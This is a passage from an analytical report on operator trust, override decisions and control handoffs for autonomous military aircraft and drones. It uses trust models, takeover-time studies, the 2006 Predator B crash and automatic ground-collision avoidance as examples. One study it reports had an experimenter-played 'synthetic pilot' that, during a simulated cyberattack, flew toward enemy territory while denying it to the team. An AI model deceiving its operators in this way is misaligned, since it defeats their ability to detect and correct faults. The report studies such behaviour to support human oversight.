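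Researchers can measure physiological signals without interrupting the operator's work. However, Webb and Hunt list heart rate as a possible sign of distrust and also suggest using it to detect danger in the surroundings. If a pilot's heart rate rises as a missile approaches, researchers cannot tell from the signal alone whether the pilot has stopped trusting the drone. Reliance behaviour is probably the most useful measure for a fielded platform, as long as researchers also record what else the operator was doing.

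### A model of how trust changes

A questionnaire at the end of an experiment gives one level of trust, but a platform's designers need to know how it rises and falls. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a model that keeps two running totals, α for evidence in the platform's favour and β for evidence against it. Together, the totals define a Beta distribution, a probability curve over values between 0 and 1. The model's estimate of trust is the mean of this curve:

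trust = α ÷ (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount to β. These amounts and the starting values of α and β vary from person to person. The software estimates them from the person's trust ratings during practice and from earlier users' data. For most people in the study, a failure added more than a success did.

Suppose a pilot starts with α and β both at 2, a success adds 1 to α, and a failure adds 3 to β.

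| Experience so far | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 5 successes | 7 | 2 | 0.78 |
| 10 successes | 12 | 2 | 0.86 |
| Then 1 failure | 12 | 5 | 0.71 |
| Then 18 more successes | 30 | 5 | 0.86 |

The single failure lowers trust by 0.15, about 16 times as much as one more success would have raised it. The platform then needs 18 successes to regain the trust it lost. A failure lowers trust less after a longer record. If the pilot had seen 100 successes first, trust would have fallen only from 0.98 to 0.95.

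That stability is dangerous when conditions change. If the aircraft flew into haze after those 100 successes and then failed at every other task, the pilot's modeled trust would take another 100 tasks to fall to 0.5, because the successes in clear air would still count in full. A pilot who kept a separate score for haze, starting from 0.5, would be down to 0.29 after one failure. Guo and Yang acknowledged that their model assumes constant reliability, which does not hold in off-nominal conditions.

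Guo and Yang tested the model on data that Yang and colleagues had published in 2017, from 39 people who each did 100 trials with four simulated drones. Participants steered the drones and looked for threats in their images, with help from an imperfect automatic detector, and rated their trust after every trial. The model received the ratings from the first ten trials and from every tenth trial after that. Its typical error was 0.072 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. The comparison somewhat favours the new model, because Guo and Yang removed the older models' inputs about the operator's behaviour to compare all three on equal terms.

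Asking participants for ratings more often improved the predictions. The error was 0.059 with a rating every two trials and 0.085 with one every 25. But a pilot in combat could not keep stopping to give ratings.

The model did not predict everyone's trust. Some participants' ratings swung widely, and four people reported almost no trust regardless of what the drones did. A platform that adapted to the predicted trust of an average operator would serve these people badly.

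Later models relax some of the assumptions. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) updates its estimate of trust at every step of a task instead of only at the end, which suits a patrol that can go wrong halfway through. According to Kalluri's *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), Guo and colleagues extended their approach in 2024 to teams of several people and robots, where trust can also spread indirectly.

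### Whether a surprising action is a fault

These models assume that the operator knows whether the platform has succeeded or failed, but the operator may not know when software chooses its own actions. Major Greg Search (2026) describes this difficulty from experience in *A Rulebook for Surprises*, an essay for War on the Rocks. He was the first Air Force pilot to operate a CCA, and during test flights in autumn 2025 he stood ready to override its software.

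When the software first flew one of these drones, it had to hold an altitude and airspeed inside an area on the map and choose which way to turn to stay there. This would have been easy for a human pilot or an ordinary autopilot, but at one point the aircraft made an inappropriate turn. Search ordered it onto a heading the team had planned beforehand, to reduce the chance of another unexpected turn and a collision.

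Test pilots instinctively stop when a machine surprises them, and aircrew procedures also treat surprises as malfunctions. Search argues that this is the wrong rule for software whose value lies in finding solutions its operator did not think of, and that operators should instead judge whether the aircraft is being "smart or broken".

The probability that a surprising action is faulty depends on how common faults are, as well as on how odd the action looks. Suppose that 2 per cent of a collaborative combat aircraft's actions are faulty, and that 60 per cent of faulty actions and 5 per cent of sound ones surprise the pilot. Of 10,000 actions, 200 are faulty, and 120 of these surprise the pilot. The other 9,800 are sound, and 490 of these surprise the pilot. Only 120 of the 610 surprising actions, or about 20 per cent, are faulty.

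If an enemy jams the aircraft and the share of faulty actions rises to 20 per cent, there are 1,200 surprising faults and 400 surprising sound actions. A surprising action is then 75 per cent likely to be a fault, even if the aircraft makes exactly the same turn as it did before the jamming.

Both results assume that sound actions surprise the pilot equally often in all conditions. The table shows what happens when that rate changes.

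| Condition | Sound actions that surprise the pilot | Surprising faults per 10,000 actions | Surprising sound actions per 10,000 | Chance that a surprise is a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5% | 120 | 490 | 20% |
| Normal, with a pilot who knows the software well | 1% | 120 | 98 | 55% |
| Jamming | 5% | 1,200 | 400 | 75% |
| Jamming, with more unfamiliar manoeuvres | 20% | 1,200 | 1,600 | 43% |

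A pilot who knows the software well is rarely surprised by sound actions, so a surprise is a stronger sign of a fault. The last row may be the most realistic for jamming, because an aircraft responding properly to interference will probably do things the pilot has seldom seen. The pilot may also not know that the enemy is jamming the aircraft, and so may start with the wrong estimate of the fault rate.

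An action can also be unsafe without surprising the pilot. In these examples, 40 per cent of faulty actions look normal to the pilot. Under jamming with the original 5 per cent rate, nearly one in ten unsurprising actions is faulty.

### When to override

A 20 per cent chance of a fault may or may not justify an override, depending on the harm that each mistake would do. The pilot can override a sound action or let a faulty one continue. Overriding is the better choice if:

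chance of a fault × harm of letting a fault continue > chance that the action is sound × harm of overriding a sound action

Since the two chances add up to 1, the chance of a fault at which the pilot should start to override is:

override threshold = harm of overriding a sound action ÷ (harm of overriding a sound action + harm of letting a fault continue)

If letting a fault continue does three times as much harm as overriding a sound action, the threshold for overriding is 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 25 per cent. In normal conditions, the chance of a fault is 20 per cent, so the pilot should let the surprising turn continue. Under jamming, the chance is 43 per cent even at the lower estimate, so the pilot should override. If the turn points the drone at another aircraft, a fault might do 99 times as much harm as a needless override, and the threshold falls to 1 per cent. If overriding would send a sound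 aircraft into enemy radar coverage and do four times as much harm as letting a fault continue, the threshold rises to 80 per cent.

The formula holds only if an override always corrects the fault. If an override works only half the time and otherwise changes nothing, the 25 per cent threshold rises to 40 per cent. An override that had to pass through a faulty autopilot might achieve nothing.

The pilot can also check before deciding. A threshold of 25 per cent implies that an uncorrected fault does three times as much harm as a needless override, or 3 units against 1. In normal conditions, letting the turn continue does an expected 0.6 units of harm, so a check that settled the matter would be worthwhile if the delay did less harm than that. Under jamming, with a 75 per cent chance of a fault, an immediate override does an expected 0.25 units of harm, so a check would be better only if it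 were very quick. Checking is most useful when the chance of a fault is near the threshold.

Search's decision to intervene fits this reasoning. Overriding a sound turn would have lost the team part of a test, whereas allowing a wrong one could have caused a collision. The software was also more likely than usual to be at fault because it was new and on its first live flight. In combat, the same turn might be drawing an enemy's attention away from the pilot, so overriding it could be the more harmful mistake.

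The crews in the Canadian flight tests also described thresholds, in their case for how much trust they needed before they would leave the software in control. They needed very little during taxiing, more during the take-off run and the most at landing. The software had not changed, but a failure near the ground would do more harm and leave less time to recover. The sensations of flight affected the crews too. In tests that shook the aircraft to measure its stability, pilots accepted larger and faster movements when flying by hand than when the software was flying, although they knew the software had finer control.

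Operators should count the harm a failure could cause only once when deciding whether to override a platform. An operator who trusts a platform less because its failures are harmful, and then lowers the override threshold for the same reason, will override too often.

### The proposed agent manual

Pilots can't do this arithmetic in a dogfight, so someone has to do it for them beforehand. Search proposes an "agent manual" that would cover the software on every airframe that carries it. Air Combat Command has drafted three volumes of operating manuals for CCAs. Search has reviewed them, but he knows of no guidance that teaches operators how to judge a surprising action.

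The manual would classify tasks by how hard they are for the software, which may differ from how hard they are for a person. If one corner of a patrol area becomes unavailable, a human pilot would adjust the route, but software trained on rectangular areas may have many new options and may cut the corner to cover more ground. Search argues that such software might adapt more easily from supporting ground troops to a strike mission than from a rectangular area to an irregular one.

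The manual would also give operators probabilities to use instead of intuition. Simulators could produce a map of how reliable the software is at each task, and operators would adjust it for differences between simulated and real sensor data. Finally, the manual would treat the operator's attention as part of the risk. A pilot racing to intercept an enemy may be able to send a drone only one instruction every five minutes, so a task that needs more frequent instructions should count as harder.

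Search rejects some simpler options. He thinks a manual that told crews to "expect the unexpected" would be too vague to help them, and that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is too general for such details. He also does not want senior leaders to dictate how combat units use the aircraft. He writes in a personal capacity, and the Air Force has not adopted the proposal.

The proposal is sound in principle, but the probabilities will be hardest to estimate where operators need them most. The Air Force can measure how often the software errs in simulated jamming, but an enemy may jam it in a way that nobody has simulated. A software update can also introduce a bug, as Search points out, so the figures may suddenly be out of date. A range such as "between 10 and 40 per cent" would reflect this uncertainty better than a single figure, and a pilot would still know to override if the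 threshold were 5 per cent.

Operators would also need the aircraft's own manual alongside the agent manual, because the same decision-making software could be reliable on one airframe and unsafe on another. The YFQ-42A crash happened because the autopilot had miscalculated that aircraft's weight and balance.

### Evidence on trust when platforms fail

*Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2019) examined how repeated drone failures affect trust. The Wizard of Oz study had 44 participants in 22 teams. In each team, one person navigated, another took photographs, and an experimenter played a "synthetic" pilot that communicated by text in a limited vocabulary. The teams flew ten simulated missions of up to 40 minutes each, in two sessions a week or two apart.

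The researchers introduced three kinds of problem. Displays failed, the synthetic pilot misunderstood messages or failed to anticipate what the team needed, and in the last mission a simulated cyberattack sent the drone towards enemy territory while the pilot denied this. Teams overcame about 65 per cent of the display failures, 64 per cent of the pilot's failures and 41 per cent of the attacks.

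Trust in the synthetic pilot fell between the first questionnaire, after mission 4, and the second, after mission 10. The attack, in which the pilot flew towards the enemy and denied it, came in the last ten minutes of mission 10, shortly before the second questionnaire. Trusting the pilot less after that is good calibration, although McNeese and colleagues treat the fall as a loss of trust that needs explaining. The study had no comparison group without failures, so it cannot separate the effect of the attack from that of longer experience.

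The paper also reports that teams that performed poorly trusted the pilot less, but the evidence is thin. It comes from a question about whether participants would tell the pilot about their mistakes, and the only marked difference in answers was between the weak and middling teams. The paper also describes its answer scale in two opposite ways. Even if the relationship is real, poor performance may have lowered trust rather than the reverse, as McNeese and colleagues acknowledge. Members of the weaker teams also trusted each other less, which fits the idea that failure lowers trust in everyone involved.

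Kalluri's later simulation suggests that high trust can accompany poor performance. Simulated teams with an unreliable robot had the highest trust score, 73.2, and completed only 33.4 per cent of their tasks. The most productive teams had the lowest trust score, 38.2. These results follow from the rules Kalluri wrote into the simulation, not from observations of people, but they show why a high trust score is a poor goal in itself.

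How much people know about AI also affects how much they rely on it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, using the aircraft-identification task that West Point cadets later did. They found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task and on how competent the AI was said to be.

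A little knowledge of AI may therefore be riskier than none, but the survey compared different people, so it cannot show that a short course would make an individual over-rely on AI. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the later West Point results suggest training could reduce automation bias in the armed forces, but that the cadets' training was probably not typical of the military.

A machine's demonstrated skill does not settle how far to trust it. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, linked to DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, an AI agent decisively beat a highly skilled fighter pilot in a simulated dogfight, yet the Belfer Center (2025) lists human trust among the remaining limitations. A dogfight score measures what the software can do in one kind of contest, but a pilot deciding whether to rely on it under jamming needs to know how it performs in those conditions.

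### Trust repair and "trust satisficing"

After a failure, a machine can try to regain trust by apologising, explaining, promising to do better or denying responsibility. According to Webb and Hunt, apologies work better soon after the failure, explanations work less well when the failure was severe, and no method has proved best overall. Kalluri cites a 2023 study by Esterwood and Robert in which, after three failures, none of the four fully restored people's belief that a robot was trustworthy.

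An explanation from a fighter drone could help its pilot if it identified which function had failed and in which conditions, because the pilot could then keep trusting the rest of the aircraft. An apology would be of little use. A message that restores trust can do harm if nobody has fixed the fault, because the pilot then goes back to over-trusting the platform.

Webb and Hunt argue that research has concentrated too much on repairing trust. Trust can drift without any obvious failure, and the amount a team needs also changes during a mission. They propose "trust satisficing", keeping trust good enough for the task at hand. During a mission, the system would estimate trust from signs such as overrides and the human's distance from the robot, then compare it with what the task requires. If trust fell short, the system could try to raise it, or lower the amount required by giving the human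 more control. It could also lower excessive trust by warning that a task may be beyond the robot's abilities.

In a 2024 experiment, 22 participants each worked with two robots in a large test area while researchers tracked everyone's movements. In one condition, the researchers interrupted communications. Changes in participants' trust correlated with how closely their movements matched those of the robot they used most. After an unresponsive robot failed to help, one participant told the researchers, "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust." Measuring how closely a person's movements match a robot's might therefore give early warning of falling trust when the person is on foot, but it is hard to see an equivalent for a pilot and a drone that are miles apart.

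The proposal improves on the idea that more trust is always better, but a level of trust that is good enough for the task may not be justified by the platform's reliability. Suppose a task requires the pilot to accept a drone's identifications without checking them, and the drone is right only half the time in haze. Raising the pilot's trust until the team can do the task would be a mistake. The system should give the pilot more control or abandon the task. Webb and Hunt's framework allows for giving the pilot more control, but deciding when to do so requires a reliable estimate of the drone's abilities.

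Letting a platform respond to its operator's distrust carries a related danger. Webb and Hunt suggest that closer monitoring and more frequent overrides could prompt a robot to begin repairing trust. But operators often should monitor a platform more closely when conditions are off-nominal, and a platform that tried to reassure them would discourage that precaution. It would be safer for the platform to report its condition and let the operator decide how much to trust it.

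### Whether coordination matters more than trust

There is a good case that designers should worry less about trust and more about coordination, meaning whether operator and platform exchange the right information at the right time. Designers can observe coordination directly and improve it with better messages and displays, but they have to infer trust, because it is an attitude. McNeese and colleagues report that in an earlier study, teams with a synthetic pilot performed as well as all-human teams overall but communicated and coordinated less well. In the 2019 experiment, teams used communication to solve two problems that trusting the pilot more would not have solved. They overcame a display failure by communicating quickly enough to take a good photograph within 400 seconds, and they overcame the synthetic pilot's misunderstandings by consistently sending it correct information.

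If a designer can provide only one, a clearer report of the platform's intentions is a better choice than a system for estimating the pilot's trust. The case for this is strong in routine work and in many failures. The clearer report may also improve trust calibration, because it gives the pilot something to judge the platform by.

Coordination depends on messages, and an operator has to decide whether to believe them. During a lost link there may be no messages, and under deception they may be wrong. In the simulated cyberattack, the synthetic pilot kept answering the team and denying that the drone was heading for enemy territory, so further discussion with it would not have helped. To overcome the attack, the navigator or the photographer had to disbelieve the pilot, trust their own reading of the route and report the problem to someone else.

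## Transferring control between platform and operator

An operator who decides to override a platform needs time to take control of it. The towboat captain in California had no means of taking control. Control also passes to the platform when a broken link leaves it to operate alone, and a few systems take control from a human who is about to crash. In every case, the operator or system receiving control must have information about the platform's state and be able to act before harm occurs.

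### The steps of a takeover

A takeover begins with an alert and ends only when the platform has changed what it is doing:

takeover time = alert + attention + understanding + decision + input + link delay + platform response

margin = time left before harm − takeover time

Suppose a CCA has drifted off course under jamming and will enter a neutral country's airspace in 40 seconds. Its run-time monitor issues a takeover request. The table shows the steps that follow (all figures are invented).

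| Step | What happens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | The monitor confirms the drift, and a warning appears in the F-22. | 2 |
| Attention | The pilot breaks off from a radar contact and looks at the warning. | 6 |
| Understanding | The pilot works out where the CCA really is and what it is doing. | 12 |
| Decision | The pilot chooses a new heading. | 7 |
| Input | The pilot enters the heading. | 4 |
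| Link delay | The command travels to the CCA. | 1 |
| Platform response | The CCA turns away from the border. | 10 |

The steps add up to 42 seconds, so the CCA is still turning when it crosses the border. Understanding is the longest step. Halving the link delay would save only half a second, but a message that gave the true position and the direction of the border might halve the time for understanding and leave a margin of 4 seconds.

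With a less agile aircraft, the last step may take the longest instead. Shively and Fern (2016), in *NASA UAS Integration Into the NAS Project Detect and Avoid Display Evaluations*, timed drone pilots in simulators as they avoided other air traffic. The pilots needed about 15 seconds to respond to an urgent alert, and about 10 more if they had to agree the manoeuvre with air traffic control. The aircraft then took about 30 seconds to manoeuvre. It had to finish about 35 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest, so the pilot needed the alert roughly 90 seconds before that point:

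15 + 10 + 30 + 35 = 90 seconds

Even a pilot who responded instantly, without calling anyone, would have needed 65 seconds' notice. Better displays can't shorten that time, and only earlier detection or a more agile aircraft would help.

### How long drone pilots take

The 15-second figure depends on the setting. In a simpler simulation with ten pilots, Shively and Fern measured an average of 7 seconds for the same kind of urgent alert, and under 4 seconds when the system ordered the pilot to climb or descend. An order removes most of the decision step, but also most of the pilot's chance to notice that the order is wrong.

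Williams (2019), in *Minimum Information Requirements for an Unmanned Aircraft System Detect-and-Avoid Traffic Display*, tried to make conflicts with other aircraft less expected than in most such experiments. Thirty-two pilots each flew a simulated drone for about 45 minutes to find and photograph fires, and only two other aircraft came close enough to require a manoeuvre. Only one of these conflicts set off an audible alert. Half of the pilots also had an alert box in their main field of view.

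With sound, the drone began to manoeuvre 21 seconds after the alert on average, usually after the pilot had called air traffic control. Without sound, the average was 40 seconds. In five of the 64 encounters, the pilot never noticed the alert. All five occurred without sound and without the alert box. (Williams counted each of them as 67 seconds, slightly longer than the slowest real response.)

A response can be late or wrong, so Williams also recorded how often the drone lost safe separation, defined as roughly 4,000 feet horizontally and 450 feet vertically. This happened in 28 per cent of the encounters with sound and 66 per cent of those without. A display that marked which headings and altitudes to avoid cut the overall rate from about 63 to 31 per cent. The 21-second average makes the pilots' performance look better than it was, because they often lost separation even when they heard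 the alert. They had also rehearsed traffic alerts twice that day, so they would probably do worse when caught by surprise.

A good alert may help the operator understand a problem without helping to solve it. In *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, Gundappa, Ellsiepen and colleagues (2024) ran an online study in which 400 people, who did not need drone experience, watched videos of a simulated drone getting into trouble. After a 10-second takeover request, participants had 7 seconds to choose one of six actions. They chose correctly 49 per cent of the time when the request was only a pair of beeps, 51 per cent when the display also highlighted the relevant sensor readings, and 57 per cent when a voice stated the problem as well. Shortening the spoken sentence to a fragment such as "Strong wind! High altitude!" cut about a second of speech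 but did not make people faster or more accurate.

In five of the 20 scenarios, the extra information could mislead participants. It told them that a propeller or camera had failed, and many chose to land, although an icon on the same display showed that landing was impossible there. The display did not highlight that icon because it was not the reason for the takeover request. Trained operators would probably check it, but the result suggests that a takeover request should show which actions are still available as well as what has gone wrong.

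Better automation can also lengthen the understanding step, as the lumberjack effect suggests. In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews* (2024), participants in a simulated reconnaissance task worked with one of two autopilots. The one that avoided collisions by itself was safer and more predictable than the one that only followed waypoints. But under high workload, 44 per cent of participants using it answered a question about the situation correctly, compared with 70 per cent of those using the simpler one.

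### What driving studies add

Far more studies cover takeovers in cars, where the automation drives until it reaches its design limits and then prompts the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on the subject. It cites an earlier analysis of 520 cases in which the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, although individual studies' averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. It also presents an average of only 1.14 seconds, calculated from 1,143 takeovers in real cars that four manufacturers reported. This average may be lower because the people at the wheel were test drivers who were already watching the road.

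Drivers appear to respond several times faster than drone pilots, but part of the difference comes from how their response times are measured. Liang and colleagues count a takeover as complete at the driver's first deliberate input, typically turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake by more than 10 per cent. A driver who brakes after two seconds may not yet have understood the situation. Williams measured the time until the drone began its manoeuvre, by which point the pilot had usually understood the conflict, chosen a manoeuvre and talked to a controller.

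Two patterns in the driving data probably hold for military operators too. First, a minority of people take much longer than average to take over. Suppose nine operators out of ten take over in 12 seconds and the tenth takes 60 (invented figures). The average is 16.8 seconds, but a platform that allows 20 seconds would still give one operator in ten too little time. Second, people under time pressure react sooner but control the vehicle worse, so a fast takeover is only weak evidence that the operator is controlling the vehicle well.

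How much time to allow for a takeover is less clear. The driving studies suggest time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. With these budgets, drivers on average took over in 2.65 seconds and had 6 seconds left. But in most of these studies the suggested budget was the longest one tested, so the best budget may be longer. A budget can also be too long, because drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm.

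Takeover times from driving research do not transfer to uncrewed aircraft. A driver feels the vehicle move, controls it without a link delay and has one familiar task. The human-factors researcher Alan Hobbs points out in Flight Safety Australia's *The unseen hand* that a remote pilot may not know the aircraft has flown into hail. An F-22 pilot controlling an uncrewed aircraft also has the F-22 to fly. Allowing 7 seconds for a takeover, as driving studies most commonly do, would be far too short for either pilot.

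### The 2006 Predator B crash

On 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone on patrol for US Customs and Border Protection crashed in the Arizona desert, within 100 yards of a house, after its pilot moved to the next console. Although control did not pass from the platform to a human or between two humans, the accident is a clear example of the danger, in any takeover, that the new controls may not match the state of the aircraft.

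The ground station had two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera operator. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Brief of Accident* (2007), one lever had a different function on each. At the pilot's console, pushing it forward opened the fuel valve, and moving it to the middle closed the valve and stopped the engine. At the camera console, the same lever adjusted the camera's iris, and operators usually left it in the middle.

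When his console froze, the pilot transferred control to the camera console without first matching the levers, a step the checklist required. He later said he had been in a hurry. The lever was in its middle position, which signaled the aircraft to cut off the fuel. An engine-out warning appeared on the display 4 seconds after the transfer, and the station continued to receive data for another 2 minutes and 2 seconds. Moving one lever forward during that time might have allowed the engine to restart.

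The pilot noticed that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The audible warning did not help, because the station used the same tone for every fault. A technician heard it and thought the satellite link had failed. They spent nearly all of the two minutes available trying to understand the problem, although the input that might have saved the aircraft would have taken only a second.

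The crew then shut down the ground transmitter so that the aircraft would start its lost-link routine, climb to 15,000 feet and wait for them to regain contact. Without engine power, it could not climb. It sank below the ground station's line of sight, and the crew never regained control. The backup satellite link was unavailable because the aircraft had switched it off to save its battery after the engine stopped.

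The NTSB named two probable causes: the pilot's failure to use the checklist, and the absence of the instructor who was supposed to be in the ground station whenever the pilot flew. The pilot had 519 hours on the earlier Predator A, whose console has no such lever to match, and only 27 on the Predator B. According to his training record, he had not completed the lesson on airborne handovers. The consoles had also frozen 16 times since the previous December, and nobody had found out why.

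The checklist was a poor defence, because the crew needed it just when they were most likely to skip it. The first of 22 recommendations in the NTSB's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* was to modify the system so that crews could not shut down the engine inadvertently. Another was to make warnings distinct and present them in order of urgency. Software could have compared the two levers instantly and blocked the transfer until they matched.

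### Lost-link routines

When the link is lost, control passes from the operator to the platform without anyone deciding to transfer it. The crew has to choose the routine the platform will then follow before the mission, without knowing where or why the link will break.

When the Predator B lost its link, it turned to a preset heading and climbed at full power for 51 seconds, unless it was already near or above a preset altitude. It then flew to a point 2.5 nautical miles away and followed a stored route until the link returned. It could not land by itself, so if the link never returned, it would run out of fuel and crash somewhere along the route. The route's planners had checked it only against an internet satellite map, with some images up to three years old, so they could not be sure the aircraft would stay clear of houses.

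An operator also needs to know which lost-link routine is loaded. On the accident flight, a different pilot had set the initial altitude to 9,000 feet, so even with a working engine the aircraft might not have climbed to 15,000 feet as the crew expected. Air traffic controllers expected it to follow the course it had flown after earlier link losses, and nobody told them which route was active. The NTSB recommended that routes avoid people on the ground, improve the chances of regaining the link, and end at a safe place to crash. It also recommended that pilots learn what the aircraft will do on its own.

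In wartime, the routine an aircraft follows after losing its radio link can put the aircraft or its operator at risk. A predictable route helps air traffic controllers, but an enemy who has seen it once can wait along it. Climbing may restore the link but also expose the aircraft to radar. Flying home may lead the enemy to the operator. An enemy who jams the radio may also jam satellite navigation, so a routine that depends on satellite positions can fail just when the aircraft needs it. A short wait before starting the routine avoids unnecessary detours when a ridge blocks the signal for a few seconds, but nobody supervises the aircraft during that wait.

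### Terminal guidance under jamming in Ukraine

A small attack drone that loses its link just before it reaches its target would fail its mission if it turned back. In Ukraine, where jamming is heavy and low-flying drones also lose their signal behind buildings and hills, some drones carry onboard terminal guidance for the last part of the flight. The operator flies by video and marks a target, such as a vehicle, in the image. Software then follows the marked object from frame to frame and steers towards it, even if the link is lost.

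This is a handoff from human to platform that the human usually cannot reverse. While the link holds, the operator can watch and call off the attack. After it breaks, the attack rests on what the operator last saw:

time without human control = distance to target when the link breaks ÷ speed

A drone flying at 25 metres per second that loses its link 300 metres from a target vehicle flies unsupervised for 12 seconds (invented figures). In that time, the vehicle may pass behind a building, and the software may start to follow a similar vehicle or a wreck. Civilians may also approach the target. If the operator marks the target earlier, the drone is more likely to receive the instruction before jamming cuts the link, but the operator has a worse view of the target and the unsupervised flight may be longer.

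The software takes over only the task of following a target that a person has chosen. If it looked for a new target after losing the first, it would be making the choice that most needs human judgement when its images are least reliable. If a drone limited to tracking loses its target, a sensible default would be to break off and come down away from people, although a military user may object that this wastes the drone.

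### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

Fighter pilots sometimes fly working aircraft into the ground because they are distracted, disoriented or unconscious. Older systems warned the pilot, who then had to react. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Whitcomb, Processor et al., 2011) argued that further large reductions in accidents would require a system that also flew the aircraft out of danger and then returned control to the pilot.

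The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 and the F-35 takes control from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It uses satellite navigation and a digital terrain database to compare the aircraft's projected path with the ground, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). It intervenes when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds remain to begin a recovery, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. That is too late for an unaided pilot to recover. The system rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and then returns control to the pilot.

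The designers chose such a late moment to avoid nuisance activations, or interventions the pilot did not need. Fighter pilots often dive towards the ground on purpose. Suppose that pilots would recover unaided from all but one of 10,000 steep dives (invented figures). A system that stepped in five seconds before the last safe moment might interrupt thousands of sound manoeuvres to prevent one crash. With half a second left, almost every pilot who was going to pull up already has, so an intervention is very likely to be necessary.

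The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* lists "Do No Harm" as the top requirement for a ground collision avoidance system, meaning that the system must not make flying less safe. The second is "Do Not Interfere" unless a collision is imminent. If the system cannot verify the aircraft's attitude from its sensors, it disables itself. This is sensible when a pilot is flying, but a sensor fault can then remove the protection when the pilot is already in difficulty, so the pilot needs a clear sign that the system is off.

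Air Combat Command describes a case in which a student pilot lost consciousness under high acceleration and was less than four seconds from hitting the ground. His F-16 automatically rolled upright, climbed and levelled off while his instructor watched. No human takeover could have saved him. The first pilot the system saved was conscious and also pulled back on the stick, reaching seven times the force of gravity. He recovered about 1,300 feet higher than the system would have alone. The pilot and the system could safely act together because both were commanding a climb. A pilot can also override the system, according to Defence Blog.

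AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. It states that three-quarters of F-16 fatalities occur when pilots fly working aircraft into the ground, and that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these deaths. The count of aircraft saved is stronger evidence than the 98 per cent figure, which is an estimate by an organisation that helped develop the system.

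*Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides cleared for release in 2017, reports that the pilot community fiercely resisted the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) despite its potential to save lives. The developers interviewed and surveyed pilots, made the system's workings visible and revised the design repeatedly. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* reported four confirmed saves, the first in Syria. Lyons, Ho and colleagues reported in 2016 that test pilots' trust in the system depended on the absence of nuisance activations, on manoeuvres that resembled a pilot's own, and on training.

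Test pilots had seen the system demonstrated and understood it unusually well, so their reasons may differ from a squadron pilot's. The finding about nuisance activations is still plausible, because a pilot who has once lost control to the system unnecessarily has reason to switch it off. Avoiding such activations also remains an engineering problem, and Altunkaya and Ozkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design*, judged that the research literature had not addressed it sufficiently.

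The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is good evidence that a machine may override a human, but only under narrow conditions. The danger is easy to define, climbing is nearly always the right response, and the pilot gets control back within seconds. A system that overrode a pilot's choice of target would meet none of these conditions.

### Four designs for a handoff

The table compares four ways of arranging a handoff. A platform can use more than one of them.

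| Design | Where it fits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate switch | Very little time is left, and the receiver already understands the situation. | The new controls may not match the platform's state. |
| Gradual transfer | There is time to pass over one function after another. | Each side may think that the other controls a function. |
| Confirmation by both sides | The handoff is planned, or the link is good and there is time. | It takes longer, and a broken link prevents it. |
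| Safe default | Nobody answers or takes control in time. | The default may be dangerous in that place. |

The Predator B's checklist called for a pilot at each console to match the controls, confirm the transfer and be ready to switch back. But the console transferred control immediately, whether or not the crew had followed the checklist. Confirmation works better when software enforces it, with a deliberate bypass for emergencies, so that a crew in a hurry has to choose to skip it.

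With gradual transfer, a pilot might first take over a CCA's heading while its software continues to control height and speed. The pilot then doesn't have to understand everything at once, and this approach suits faults that affect only one function. The display must show which functions the pilot controls at each stage, or the pilot may wait for the software to avoid a hill when it no longer has that job.

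A safe default needs a deadline:

latest start of the default = time left before harm − time the default needs

In the border example, the CCA will enter neutral airspace in 40 seconds and needs 10 to turn away, so the software can wait up to 30 seconds for the pilot. The pilot's command would arrive after 32 seconds. Turning by default at 30 seconds keeps the CCA out of neutral airspace and still gives the pilot most of the available time to decide. The default turn must not depend on the component that failed, so a CCA with a false satellite position should turn by compass. The display also has to show that the turn has begun. Otherwise the pilot's command, arriving 2 seconds later, may cancel the turn or turn the aircraft further than anyone intended.

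For most platforms, the best arrangement is probably to confirm transfers when there is time, keep an immediate switch for emergencies, and use a default when the deadline passes. This combination is harder to design than any single method because each added method makes it easier for the operator to lose track of who has control.

### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is a simple default and usually harmless for a slow vehicle in an empty field, but other platforms can't always stop safely. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in flight. It can circle, but that uses fuel and may keep it within range of enemy missiles. A boat that cuts its engine continues to drift, as the idled drone boats did in May 2025. A ground vehicle that stops on a narrow road can trap the convoy behind it under fire.

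The right default can therefore change during a mission. Suppose a supply vehicle loses its link on a road under shelling. Waiting for the link to return carries a 10 per cent chance of being hit, while driving slowly for 200 metres to reach cover carries a 2 per cent chance of a crash (invented figures), so the vehicle should drive on. In a village street, driving the same 200 metres might put people at risk, and stopping would be better even if it meant losing the vehicle.

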